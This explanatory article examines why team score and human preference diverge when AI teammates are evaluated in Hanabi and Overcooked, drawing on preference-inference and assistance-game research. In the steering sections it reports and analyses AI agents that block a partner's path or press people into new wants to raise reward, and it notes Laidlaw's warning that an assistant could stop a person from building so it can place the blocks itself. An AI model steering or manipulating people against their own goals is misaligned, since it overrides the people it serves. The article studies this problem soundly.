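# Game score versus human preference when evaluating AI teammates

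## Cooperative games, AI partners and what gets measured

Researchers who build AI partners for people often test them in cooperative games, where the players win or lose together, and usually judge a partner by the team's score. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) describes a player who scored 70 points over three games of the card game Hanabi with one AI partner, Other-Play, and 35 over three games with another, SmartBot. Afterwards, the player indicated the strongest preference for SmartBot that the scale allowed.

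Most of the evidence on how often game score and human preference diverge, and why, comes from two games, Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked.

### The two games

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) likens Hanabi to solitaire for a team. In the two-player version, the deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only their partner can see them.

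On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, names a colour or a number, and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team regains a token when it discards a card or completes a stack. A played card stays on the table if it comes next in its colour. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three bombs (sometimes called lives). The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third bomb, or when the deck runs out and each player has had one last turn. Each card in a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25.

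The published rules give a team zero points after the third bomb, while much of the research lets it keep the points for cards it had already placed. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls these strict and partial scoring. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) paired 20 people with the Other-Play agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points under partial scoring, but 45% of the games ended on the third bomb and would have scored zero under strict scoring.

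Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to identify every card the players need, so they infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a partner uses a token to point out one card, that card is probably worth playing now. Good play depends on shared habits like this, which are called *conventions*.

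Players in Overcooked can see the whole game, and the difficulty is in dividing up the work and keeping out of each other's way at speed. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, based the research version, Overcooked-AI, on the commercial video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then carry it in a dish to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the cooks make as many as they can before time runs out.

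How much the two cooks need each other depends on the kitchen layout. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup without the other. In Counter Circuit, they can save walking by passing onions across a counter, but either can also do the whole job alone. Carroll and colleagues excluded human-pair games that scored below roughly what a single player could manage, a threshold they set for Counter Circuit at 180 points, or nine soups, in about 1,200 time steps. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Who is Helping Whom?* that where a task does not require cooperation, a person can make up for an idle partner, and the team's score will not show it. In Hanabi, a player cannot make up for an idle partner this way, because players cannot see their own hands.

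### How agents train, and why the score became the yardstick

A *rule-based agent*, such as SmartBot, follows rules that people wrote. SmartBot's rules use common human conventions, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). A *learned agent* is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it plays a great many games and comes to favour the moves that bring in more reward. In these games the reward is the score or very close to it. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, also rewarded their agents early in training for useful steps such as putting an onion in a pot, then gradually reduced that extra reward to zero.

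The easiest way to give an agent a training partner is to pair it with a copy of itself, which is called *self-play*. Hu and colleagues illustrate a weakness of this method with a toy game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they choose the same one. Agents that train together will settle on one of the 1-point levers and score perfectly. Agents from two separate training runs will probably have settled on different levers, so they score nothing when paired. Strangers who pick at random among the nine can expect about 0.11 points. They would do far better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

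Hanabi allows many arbitrary conventions of this kind. Hu and colleagues found that one learned agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another, trained separately by the same method, took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the current way to measure this difference. Researchers train several agents by one method, have each play with itself and with every other agent, and enter the results in a square table. The mean of the diagonal is the *self-play score*, and the mean of all the other entries is the *cross-play score*. The agents in the hinting example had a self-play score of about 24 points out of 25 and a cross-play score of about 2.5.

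A cross-play score also depends on which agents are in the pool. The version of Other-Play that Siu and colleagues tested in 2025 averaged 23.9 points when paired with itself, 23.0 with separately trained Other-Play agents, and 16.4 with a mix of other Hanabi agents.

*Zero-shot coordination* means playing well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game, without practising together. Hu and colleagues assume that the partner has also prepared to play with strangers, which is a strong assumption when the partner is a person. Their method, Other-Play, randomly shuffles the labels that the agent's training partner sees on interchangeable parts of the game (in Hanabi, the colours), so that conventions based on arbitrary labels stop working. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, which trains one agent to play well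 with a pool of self-play agents, including untrained and half-trained versions, so that it meets different habits and levels of skill.

Both methods still maximise the score and change only whom the agent plays with, so it is natural to test the resulting agents on score too. The game calculates the score automatically, and agents can be compared directly as long as everyone scores the third bomb the same way. Testing AI agents with each other also requires no human players. Hu and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each pairing of AI agents in their table, while their human trial had 20 people play two games each. Ross Allen, one of the researchers behind the 2021 Hanabi experiment, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that "it's easier to work on AI that improves a very clean number."

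Carroll and colleagues used total reward as a proxy for the ability to coordinate. Researchers also use cross-play among AI agents as a proxy for scores with people, but *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) observes that they rarely check directly whether cross-play rankings hold up with real players. Much research relies on these proxies. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that study zero-shot coordination in Overcooked.

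### Score, preference and own goals

The *game score* is the number of points the team earns under the rules. *Partner preference* is which AI partner a person says they like better or chooses to play with. An *own goal* here is something a player wants from the game that the score does not count, or counts differently.

The partner who helps the team score highest, the one who best serves the player's own goal and the one the player prefers can be three different partners, as in this example adapted from Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. In one of their Overcooked kitchens, the team can make onion soup or tomato soup, and tomato soup takes many extra steps. They imagine a player who dislikes onions and wants to cook only with tomatoes. Suppose this player tries three partners. An onion specialist ignores the player and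 makes onion soup at full speed, and the team gets its highest score. A tomato helper fetches tomatoes all game but keeps bumping into the player on the way to the pot, and together they make the most tomato soup. A quiet partner contributes little and always steps aside, and the player enjoys this game most and would rather play with this partner again.

The word "goal" is more useful if we keep it for something the player is trying to bring about in the game. If every preference, such as one for pleasant company, counts as evidence of a goal, then it is true by definition that people want things the score leaves out, and no experiment could test that claim.

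So disliking a partner does not by itself show that the player wanted something other than points. The Hanabi player with 70 points and 35 may have wanted only points, and the experimenters did pay the highest scorer an extra $50. Someone who cares only about points can still dislike a partner whose moves make no sense to them, or believe, rightly or wrongly, that it plays badly and that the good result came despite it. Showing that a player has a goal other than points takes different evidence, such as the player giving up points for something else, the player stating their aim, or the experimenter assigning a goal at the start.

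Many experiments are not designed to detect any of this. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) treats the shared aim of scoring as many points as possible as a fixed feature of Hanabi, which players accept by choosing to play. This assumption is reasonable for comparing partners, but it means that a player with another aim will look unskilled or ungrateful.

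### The usual trial with people

In most trials that compare AI partners, a person plays a few short games with each of several agents without knowing which is which, and answers questions along the way or at the end. The answers are usually *ratings* of how much the person agrees, on a numbered scale, with statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions". In some trials, people also compare the agents directly. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people rated each of three partners after playing and then ranked the three.

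| Trial | Game | People | Play | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, 2021 | Hanabi | 29 | Three games with each of two agents | Ratings after every game, comparison at the end |
| Strouse and colleagues | Overcooked | 114 | Twenty one-minute games with agents in random order | Preference between the last two partners, after every two games |
| Siu and colleagues, 2025 | Hanabi | 241 | Four games with each of two agents, drawn from eight | Ratings after each partner, comparison at the end |
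| Attig and colleagues | Hanabi | 94 | Two games with each of two agents and one human | Ratings after each partner |
| Zhang and colleagues | Overcooked | 73 | One short game with each of six agents | Ratings of each agent |

Experimenters vary the order of the agents from person to person because people improve as they play. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first, so always placing the same agent second would have inflated its scores. For the 2025 trial, Siu and colleagues also excluded the first game with each agent from the analysis.

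Hiding the agents' identities keeps players' opinions about kinds of AI from influencing their answers, though the practice varies. After the games but before the questions, Attig and colleagues told players whether a partner had been human or artificial. The disclosure came too late to affect play, but players' existing views of machines could still influence how they rated human partners against artificial ones. The comparison between the two AI agents stayed blind.

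Some trials can't show which agent players prefer. Carroll and colleagues gave each of their 60 players a single agent, so no player could compare agents, and Hu and colleagues recorded only scores. The Overcooked trial in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used one of the shortest questionnaires. After each game, players rated one statement, about how well they and the AI coordinated as a team, on a scale from 1 to 7.

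Participants also play only a few short games. Their opinions after a minute of a cooking game or three hands of cards are close to first impressions, and are weak evidence of which partner they would want after a month. Pay can also affect what players want. In the 2025 Hanabi trial, they received $5 for finishing and another dollar for each point of their average score. This gave them a good reason to want points, which helps in testing whether people like the partners they score well with, but makes the trial poorly suited to finding out what else they might have wanted from the game.

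## Why a game score counts a partner's own goals as errors

Hanabi and Overcooked are *common-reward games*, in which both players receive the same points for everything the team does. Biswas and colleagues write this as a single shared reward function R, which gives a number of points at each step based on the state of the game and the two players' actions.

A *policy* is a rule that sets how likely a player is to take each action in each situation. The AI's policy is πA and the human's is πH. The *expected return*, J(πA, πH | R), is the average total number of points the pair collects under reward R. (Researchers often give later points slightly less weight, which doesn't affect the argument here.) The same two players can have different returns under the game's reward and under a reward that describes what the human wants.

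### The human's measured loss

Keep the AI partner fixed, and compare the human's result with the best return that any partner could reach with this AI. The gap is the human's *measured loss*:

L(πH) = max over π of J(πA, π | R) − J(πA, πH | R)

This loss is never negative. The maximum is over every policy that someone in the human's seat could follow, including πH, so it is at least J(πA, πH | R). The loss is zero only when no other policy would score higher with this AI.

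So the best result a person can get on this measure is a loss of zero. Suppose a player likes to fetch onions from the left-hand crate. If both crates are equally close, this habit does not change the loss. But if the left-hand crate is further away, the loss grows by the number of points the player misses because of the extra walking, however much they enjoy using that crate.

One player might be skilled but accept a lower score to reach a goal of their own, while another wants only points but plays clumsily. If both take each action with the same probability in every situation, they have the same πH, and therefore the same J and the same loss. The formula contains the AI's policy, the human's policy and the game's reward, but not the human's reasons for playing that way. Any two players who average the same score alongside this AI also have the same loss, even if they act differently.

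Experimenters seldom calculate this loss, because they would need to know the best possible play with each AI. But their descriptions of people still reflect the idea. Carroll and colleagues considered "human suboptimality" as an explanation for their agents' low scores with a model of a human player, but found that it could not be the only one. Yu and colleagues call players with their own goals "biased", even though they set out to train an AI that could help players with those goals. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) notes that earlier work on cooperating with a suboptimal partner assumed that the AI already knew the human's reward function. In a common-reward game, this means assuming that the human wants points.

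### An example with onions and tomatoes

In this invented example, a human and an AI cook together and earn 20 points for every soup. If both make onion soup, they finish 10 soups and score 200. If both make tomato soup, they finish only 7 and score 140, because the tomatoes are further away. The AI cooks whichever soup the human starts on, and mixing the two kinds brings no advantage.

One player loves cooking with tomatoes and values each tomato soup at 35 points, 15 more than the game awards. To this player, seven tomato soups are worth 7 × 35 = 245, while ten onion soups are worth 200. Cooking tomato soup is therefore the right choice for them, but it earns 140 points in the game instead of 200, so their measured loss is 60.

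Another player wants only points but wrongly believes that tomato soup is quicker to make. This player also cooks tomatoes, scores 140 and has a measured loss of 60.

| What both cooks make | Game score | Worth to the tomato lover | Worth to the mistaken player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 onion soups | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 7 tomato soups | 140 | 245 | 140 |

Now suppose a different AI partner stands in front of the tomatoes until the human gives up and fetches onions. This is *steering*, which means acting to change how one's partner plays instead of adapting to it. If the AI loses no cooking time by doing this, the score rises from 140 to 200 with either player. The mistaken player is better off by 60, but the tomato lover is worse off by 45. A researcher who sees only the scores will record the same 60-point improvement in both games.

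The harm depends on how much the player prefers tomato soup. Cooking it is the better choice for them only if 7 × (20 + extra) is more than 200, so the extra value must be above about 8.6 points per soup. Someone who values a tomato soup at 5 extra points would get 175 from cooking tomatoes and 200 from onions, so the highest-scoring plan still suits them best despite their preference.

### Steering real players

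An AI can learn to steer in this way. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses recorded games of Overcooked between pairs of people as training data. Under the standard reward, all soups earn the same. For one set of experiments, the researchers changed the reward so that a soup made only of tomatoes earned double. They describe people who play for the standard reward as behaving "very suboptimally" on such changed tasks, even though the same play could be perfect under the standard reward.

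The agent learned to block its partner's path to the onions when the partner seemed to be heading there. Once the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work. In games with 10 human players, the teams earned much more reward in the last 100 time steps than in the first 100.

To check where the gain came from, Hong and colleagues also paired their agents with a scripted player that always picks up onions and cannot be influenced. With this partner, the steering agent did no better than agents trained by other methods. This is good evidence that the steering agent's advantage with people came from changing what they did.

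If those people wanted points and did not know about the bonus, the agent helped them. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching, but warn that an agent that knows too little about human preferences can hinder people by pushing them to do "better" under the wrong objective. The training gives the agent no way to tell these cases apart, because it learns which behaviour brings in reward, and a player who prefers onions can act just like one who does not know that tomatoes are worth double.

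### A game with a hidden reward

Yu and colleagues model the player's own goal by giving the two players different rewards. In their *hidden-utility Markov game*, the AI tries to maximise the task reward Rt, which is the game score, while the human tries to maximise a hidden reward Rw, which only the human can see. In the invented kitchen, Rt gives 20 for any soup, while the tomato lover's Rw gives 20 for an onion soup and 35 for a tomato soup.

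A solution to this game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. With πA and πH as the pair, this means:

- J(πA, πH | Rw) ≥ J(πA, π | Rw) for every other policy π the human could follow
- J(πA, πH | Rt) ≥ J(π, πH | Rt) for every other policy π the AI could follow

According to the paper's Lemma 5.1, any human policy is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. The lemma covers only fixed policies, not people who learn or change their approach as they play.

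The proof starts from the human policy and gives the AI whichever policy scores best alongside it. Once the AI's policy is fixed, the AI is part of the human's environment, like the walls and the stove. The problem then has only one player, and the remaining step is to find a reward that makes the human's behaviour the best available.

Yu and colleagues solve it by working backwards. They add a small bonus for unpredictable play to each player's return. With the bonus, the best policy takes better actions more often, in a fixed mathematical relation to how much better they are. The player's action frequencies therefore reveal how much better one action must be than another. The researchers choose any number they like as the reward for the player's most frequent action in each state, and the rewards for the other actions follow from it. (An action that the player never takes would need a reward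 of minus infinity, so strictly the construction suits players who take every action at least occasionally.)

Without the bonus, the lemma would be trivial. A hidden reward that is always zero would satisfy it, because the player could not gain by changing policy.

The free choice in the proof means that a great many hidden rewards fit the same behaviour, so the lemma does not help identify what a player wants. If any behaviour can look ideal under some reward, then finding a reward that fits the tomato cook is no evidence that the cook has that goal. This is not a problem for Yu and colleagues, because they use the lemma to justify training an AI with partners who pursue many different hidden rewards.

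The AI in the hidden-utility game also still aims to maximize the game score, so it may steer the human away from what they prefer. The human's policy can be fixed and still include a fallback, such as "cook tomatoes, but if something blocks the way, cook onions". Suppose the AI can block the tomatoes without hurting its own work. Blocking raises the score to 200, the most this kitchen allows, so the AI has no reason to stop. The human can't reach the tomatoes and can do no better than cook onions. This is an equilibrium, and it leaves the tomato lover 45 points worse off than if the AI had helped with the tomatoes.

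### Telling goals from mistakes

The difficulty goes beyond cooperative games. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), an observer tries to infer what a person wants from their actions. The observer may even know the person's whole policy, and so can predict what they will do in any situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if the planner, given that reward, produces the observed policy.

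Their first theorem is that any reward at all can fit any policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. For the tomato cook, all of these explanations fit:

- The cook loves tomatoes and plans well.
- The cook wants points and is wrong about which soup is quicker.
- The cook wants nothing and makes tomato soup out of habit.
- The cook hates tomato soup and always picks the worst plan for their own goals.

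The last two explanations sound absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation that fits may not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that absurd explanations can be very short. A program that reproduces the cook's behaviour needs hardly any extra code to add that the cook wants nothing. Reversing a sensible explanation takes little more than two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the planning.

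They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's habits are biases and which are tastes. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. A sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, if wants and plans actually produce it. Even then, the reversed explanation, which gets every want backwards, would be about as short as the sensible one.

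Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what reasonable planning looks like. People rely on such assumptions all the time. In one of their examples, a poker player named Alice matches Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. In this hand, opposite goals lead to the same action. Seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards would help to tell them apart.

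An experimenter could do something similar in the kitchen by telling the player that onion soup is quicker. A player who was mistaken about this should switch to onions, while one who prefers tomatoes should carry on. The test assumes that someone who wants points will use good advice about how to get them, which is reasonable, though a distracted or distrustful player might not. The theorem allows experiments like this, as long as they rely on more than a record of behaviour.

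It would be just as wrong to treat every low score as a sign of another goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who fail to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. A building experiment in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how far people can fall behind programs given the same goal. People who could see a plan of the house they had to build had completed 42% of it after five minutes. Two programs trained to maximise the reward for the same kind of task had completed 96% and 97%.

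### Making the human's reward the objective

*Assistance games* change the AI's goal to achieving what a human wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the original version. A human and a robot both receive the reward R(s, aH, aR; θ), where s is the state of the world, aH and aR are their actions, and θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Because the robot's reward depends on θ, it has a reason to learn what the human wants.

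Their example is a robot that helps someone make office supplies. The robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either one. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. A robot scored on the number of items would always make 50 of each, for a total of 100. But to someone with θ = 0.9, that mix is worth 50, while 90 paperclips are worth 81.

The person acts first and can make two items, which gives the robot a clue about what they prefer. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each item is worth 1. If they make two staples, the robot may conclude that they care mostly about staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each and the robot understands that they like both about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that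 acting as if the robot were not there is not, in general, the best strategy. A person may therefore choose a worse first move to teach the robot, and an observer who looked only at that move would see a mistake.

Early assistance games had very few possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees a transparent plan of a house. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each block wrongly placed or removed. The assistant predicts which blocks belong where and what the person will do next, then uses those predictions to plan ahead.

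A standard learning method failed at this task. Most of the assistant's early guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

The paper's own method worked much better. When the assistant built walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. In a trial with people, players needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

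The experimenters chose the houses, so this trial tested whether an assistant could work out a goal it had not been told, not what players wanted for themselves. The assistant also needed a model of how people build, which corresponds to Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains why some such model is unavoidable. A robot's conclusion from one action should depend on the human's whole policy, because the policy determines how likely that action would be under each possible goal.

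The same problem arises in the invented kitchen. Suppose an assistant that aims to maximize the player's own reward sees them reach for a tomato. By its estimate, there is a probability q that the player loves tomatoes, and otherwise they want points and have made a mistake. Helping with the tomatoes is worth 245 in the first case and 140 in the second, for an average of 140 + 105q. Steering the player to onions is worth 200 either way. The assistant should help with the tomatoes if q is above 4/7, or about 57%, and steer the player to onions otherwise. If it could ask the player quickly and without much disruption, that would often be better than either.

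So even an assistant with the right objective may steer people against their wishes if its beliefs about them are wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI *overrides* a person's reward when it puts them in a situation where their actions lead to high *regret*, meaning that the result is much worse, by that reward, than if the AI had made another choice. For the tomato lover, steering has a regret of 245 − 200 = 45. For the mistaken player, steering has no regret, and going along with the tomatoes has a regret of 60. By this definition, leaving someone to make a large mistake can also count as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination.

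They also describe how uncertainty about what a person wants can encourage an AI to manipulate that person. Suppose the assistant can press the tomato lover into cooking onions, and believes there is a 10% chance that a player pressed in this way truly wants onions. If it values that outcome at 650, pressing the player is worth 0.1 × 650 + 0.9 × 200 = 245, the same as helping with the tomatoes. At any higher value, it will press. An AI that can choose which new want to instil can look for one that is very easy to satisfy. The danger comes from counting behaviour the AI itself caused as evidence of what the person wanted.

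Assistance games still change what counts as a loss. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated rounds in which the assistant sees the human's action but never the preference behind it. It measures regret using the reward set by that private preference. By that measure, the tomato lover and a partner who helps with the tomatoes have lost nothing.

### When players have agreed to go for points

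The main objection to this is that experimenters tell people to score as many points as they can, and often pay them for it. If someone accepts that task and then does something else, it seems fair to call the difference an error.

Economists use a similar method called *induced value*, in which they pay participants to make them want the outcomes the experiment calls for. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, starts from the premise that the decisions of "suitably motivated" people in a laboratory can help to develop and test theories of the wider economy. The payment must depend on what participants do, which rules out a flat fee for turning up. Participants must also understand how their actions affect the payment, and it must be large enough to outweigh the effort and anything else they care about.

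Suppose the tomato lover would give up 15 cents for the pleasure of making each tomato soup, or $1.05 for seven. At 1 cent per point, choosing tomatoes costs 60 cents in lost pay, so they still cook tomatoes. At 2 cents per point it costs $1.20, so they switch to onions even though their taste has not changed.

The 2025 Hanabi trial paid a dollar per point, a steadier incentive than the single $50 bonus in the 2021 experiment. If all players had an equal chance of winning that bonus, it was worth less than $2 to each on average, and anyone who thought they couldn't win had little reason to try for it.

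The objection holds when players understand the scoring, accept the task and earn enough from points to care about them, and the researcher wants to know how well people score under those conditions. A player who then loses points by accident has made an error by their own standard, and an AI that steers them towards a higher score helps them. But even under these conditions, a player's agreement to the task doesn't establish what caused a low score. A tomato lover who takes the money and cooks tomatoes anyway has broken the agreement but may still be an excellent cook, so estimating their skill from their measured loss of 60 would give the wrong answer.

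The agreement also covers only the reward that players know about. In some of the games that Hong and colleagues recorded for training, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to the counters. The other player did not know this, so they had never agreed to help with that task.

It also doesn't apply before anyone has asked players for points. Yu and colleagues let people play freely before telling them to score as high as possible. People who play at home usually haven't agreed to aim for a high score either, so a result from paid players may not carry over to them.

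Players who agree to pursue points may still prefer a partner who helps them score less. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), neither the AI's actual performance nor how well participants thought it performed significantly influenced which AI partner they preferred.

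## Similar scores and different ratings in Hanabi

In 2021, Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play Hanabi with a rule-based agent, SmartBot, and a learned agent, and then to compare the two. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players strongly preferred SmartBot. Researchers who had previously tested Hanabi agents with people had focused on the score, although one group had also asked players what they enjoyed.

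### Earlier trials with people

*An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) reported a trial of three rule-based agents with 224 people, many of them from online board-game forums. The baseline agent, Outer, gives hints that add to the player's knowledge, whether or not the player can use them straight away. The Intentional agent first sets a goal for each of the player's cards, such as playing or discarding it. It then predicts how the player would react to every possible hint and rejects any that would lead them to play or discard the wrong card. The Full agent does the same, and also interprets the player's own hints as if they were chosen this way.

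Intentional averaged 12.6 points with a copy of itself, slightly less than Outer's 12.8, but it scored significantly higher than Outer with people. A copy of Intentional plays only the cards it knows to be safe, so it misses the suggestion behind a hint, which a person is likely to pick up. A researcher choosing between them by self-play score would have picked Outer, the worse partner for people.

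After their first game, players rated how much they had enjoyed playing with the agent, how skilful it was and how goal-directed it seemed. Eger and colleagues then compared players with similar scores. Among those who scored between 13 and 18 points, 10 of the 14 who played with Full rated their enjoyment at the middle of the five-point scale or higher, compared with 7 of the 33 who played with Intentional. The gap is large, but the groups are small, and the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.083).

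Players who thought an agent was more goal-directed also tended to enjoy playing with it more, with a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. They answered both questions in the same survey, so a good general impression of the agent could have raised both answers. Each player rated only one agent, so the trial measured enjoyment but could not show which agent anyone preferred.

Later trials added little evidence on this point. A team led by Claire Liang collected 246 surveys in 2019. Their agent chose hints based on what the hints would imply. Fukushima and colleagues report that 41% of the people who played with it thought it was human, compared with 24% for a baseline agent. *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* (2020) presents two more experiments with intentional agents and shows that an agent can also use the timing of a person's moves as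 a clue.

Hu and colleagues' 2020 trial of Other-Play recorded only scores. The same players averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers gave each shuffled deck to two players, one with each agent. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

### Two agents and a prediction

Siu and colleagues wanted the best available agent of each kind for their experiment. SmartBot had the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent, 23.0 points, but they found no earlier test of it with people or unfamiliar AI partners. Other-Play had the highest cross-play score of any Hanabi agent, about 22, and had also done well with people.

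The researchers predicted that people would score higher with Other-Play and would prefer it. The prediction rested on two assumptions, which Ross Allen explained to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The first was that if AI agents that had never met could play well together, people who knew the game should be able to play well with one of those agents too. The second was that people generally like a partner better when they do well with it.

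Each session took place by video call and lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. After a practice game, the player played three games with each agent, in varying order and without knowing which agent was which.

After every game, players rated 12 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Some were about the result, such as "This game went well", and others were about the partner, such as "I do not trust the agent". At the end, players answered eight questions comparing the agents: which they preferred playing with, which they trusted more, which they understood more, which understood them better, which was more reliable, which was the better Hanabi player, which had the better grasp of the game, and which caused them more mental work.

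### Scores and ratings

The agents' scores did not differ significantly (t = 0.374, p = 0.709). If both agents scored equally well on average, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 71% of the time. Players' self-reported experience did not significantly affect the score either.

On the final questions, players favoured SmartBot in every comparison except mental workload, where they were split. These preferences remained significant after a correction for asking several questions. The tests compare the average answer with the neutral midpoint of the scale, so they do not show that everyone agreed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that all 29 players clearly preferred SmartBot, which goes further than the published statistics.

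The answers after each game were more mixed. Players felt significantly more comfortable with SmartBot and reported better teamwork with it. But their answers to "I do not trust the agent" and "The agent is contributing to the success of the team" did not differ significantly between the two agents. People may notice a difference more easily when they compare partners side by side, or may only decide after playing with both.

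The score correlated weakly, at about 0.28, with players' agreement that the game had gone well or that the team was playing well. It accounted for about 8% of the variation in those ratings. Players' ratings of how well they themselves or the agent had played showed no significant correlation with the score.

Players' ratings of Other-Play depended heavily on their experience. Siu and colleagues divided players by how strongly they agreed with the statement "I am experienced in Hanabi", counting the 19 who answered 6 or 7 as experts and the other 10 as novices. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly. Experts rated Other-Play much lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort and how well the player and the agent understood each other, and somewhat lower on how well the team was playing. Novices rated the two agents about the same.

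The reported tests make the gap between the groups look more certain than it is, because they appear to treat the 87 ratings of Other-Play as independent, although 29 people gave three each. In the worst case, each person's three ratings would be identical, and the t values would shrink by a factor of √3. For comfort, teamwork and mutual understanding, they would fall from 5.1–5.9 to 2.9–3.4, which is still significant with 29 people. For how well the team was playing, the value would fall from 3.6 to about 2.05, which is borderline. The finding that experts judged Other-Play more harshly as a partner is therefore fairly solid.

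The novices' result is weaker. The group had only 10 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. The definition of "novice" was also broad, since it included anyone who chose 5 on the seven-point scale, which is closer to the experienced end.

### Players who scored more with the partner they liked less

The highest score with Other-Play was 24 out of 25. Three players reached it, one of them twice, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The player with the highest combined score over all six games scored higher with Other-Play than with SmartBot and also preferred SmartBot, though slightly less strongly.

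| Self-rated experience (out of 7) | Played first with | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference (7 = strongly prefer SmartBot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Other-Play | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 7 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 6 | Other-Play | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 7 | Other-Play | 68 | 54 | 6 |

The order of play does not explain these cases. The three players who began with Other-Play scored less with SmartBot, even though they had more practice by then and scores generally rose in the second set of games. The player who met SmartBot first preferred it just as strongly as these three did, which suggests they did not favour it just because it was fresher in their minds when they answered the final questions.

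Three games are too few to show which agent would be the better partner for any one of these people, because some decks are much harder than others. That matters less here because the prediction was that people would prefer the partner they had done well with, and these four had done better with Other-Play, whether through luck or good play.

They also had unusually high scores, so their results don't show how common this pattern was. Among the ten players with the largest differences between their two totals, six did better with Other-Play and four with SmartBot. The largest difference, 57 points over three games, favoured SmartBot. A more informative analysis would check across all 29 players whether those who gained more from an agent also liked it more.

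### Why players may have disliked Other-Play

Some players complained that Other-Play ignored their hints. After it had failed to act on several, one said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." A hint uses up a turn and a token, so a player whose hint is ignored has wasted both. Some players then stopped trying to work with the agent. According to Siu and colleagues, this was often why people reported little mental effort with Other-Play, which helps explain the split answers about workload.

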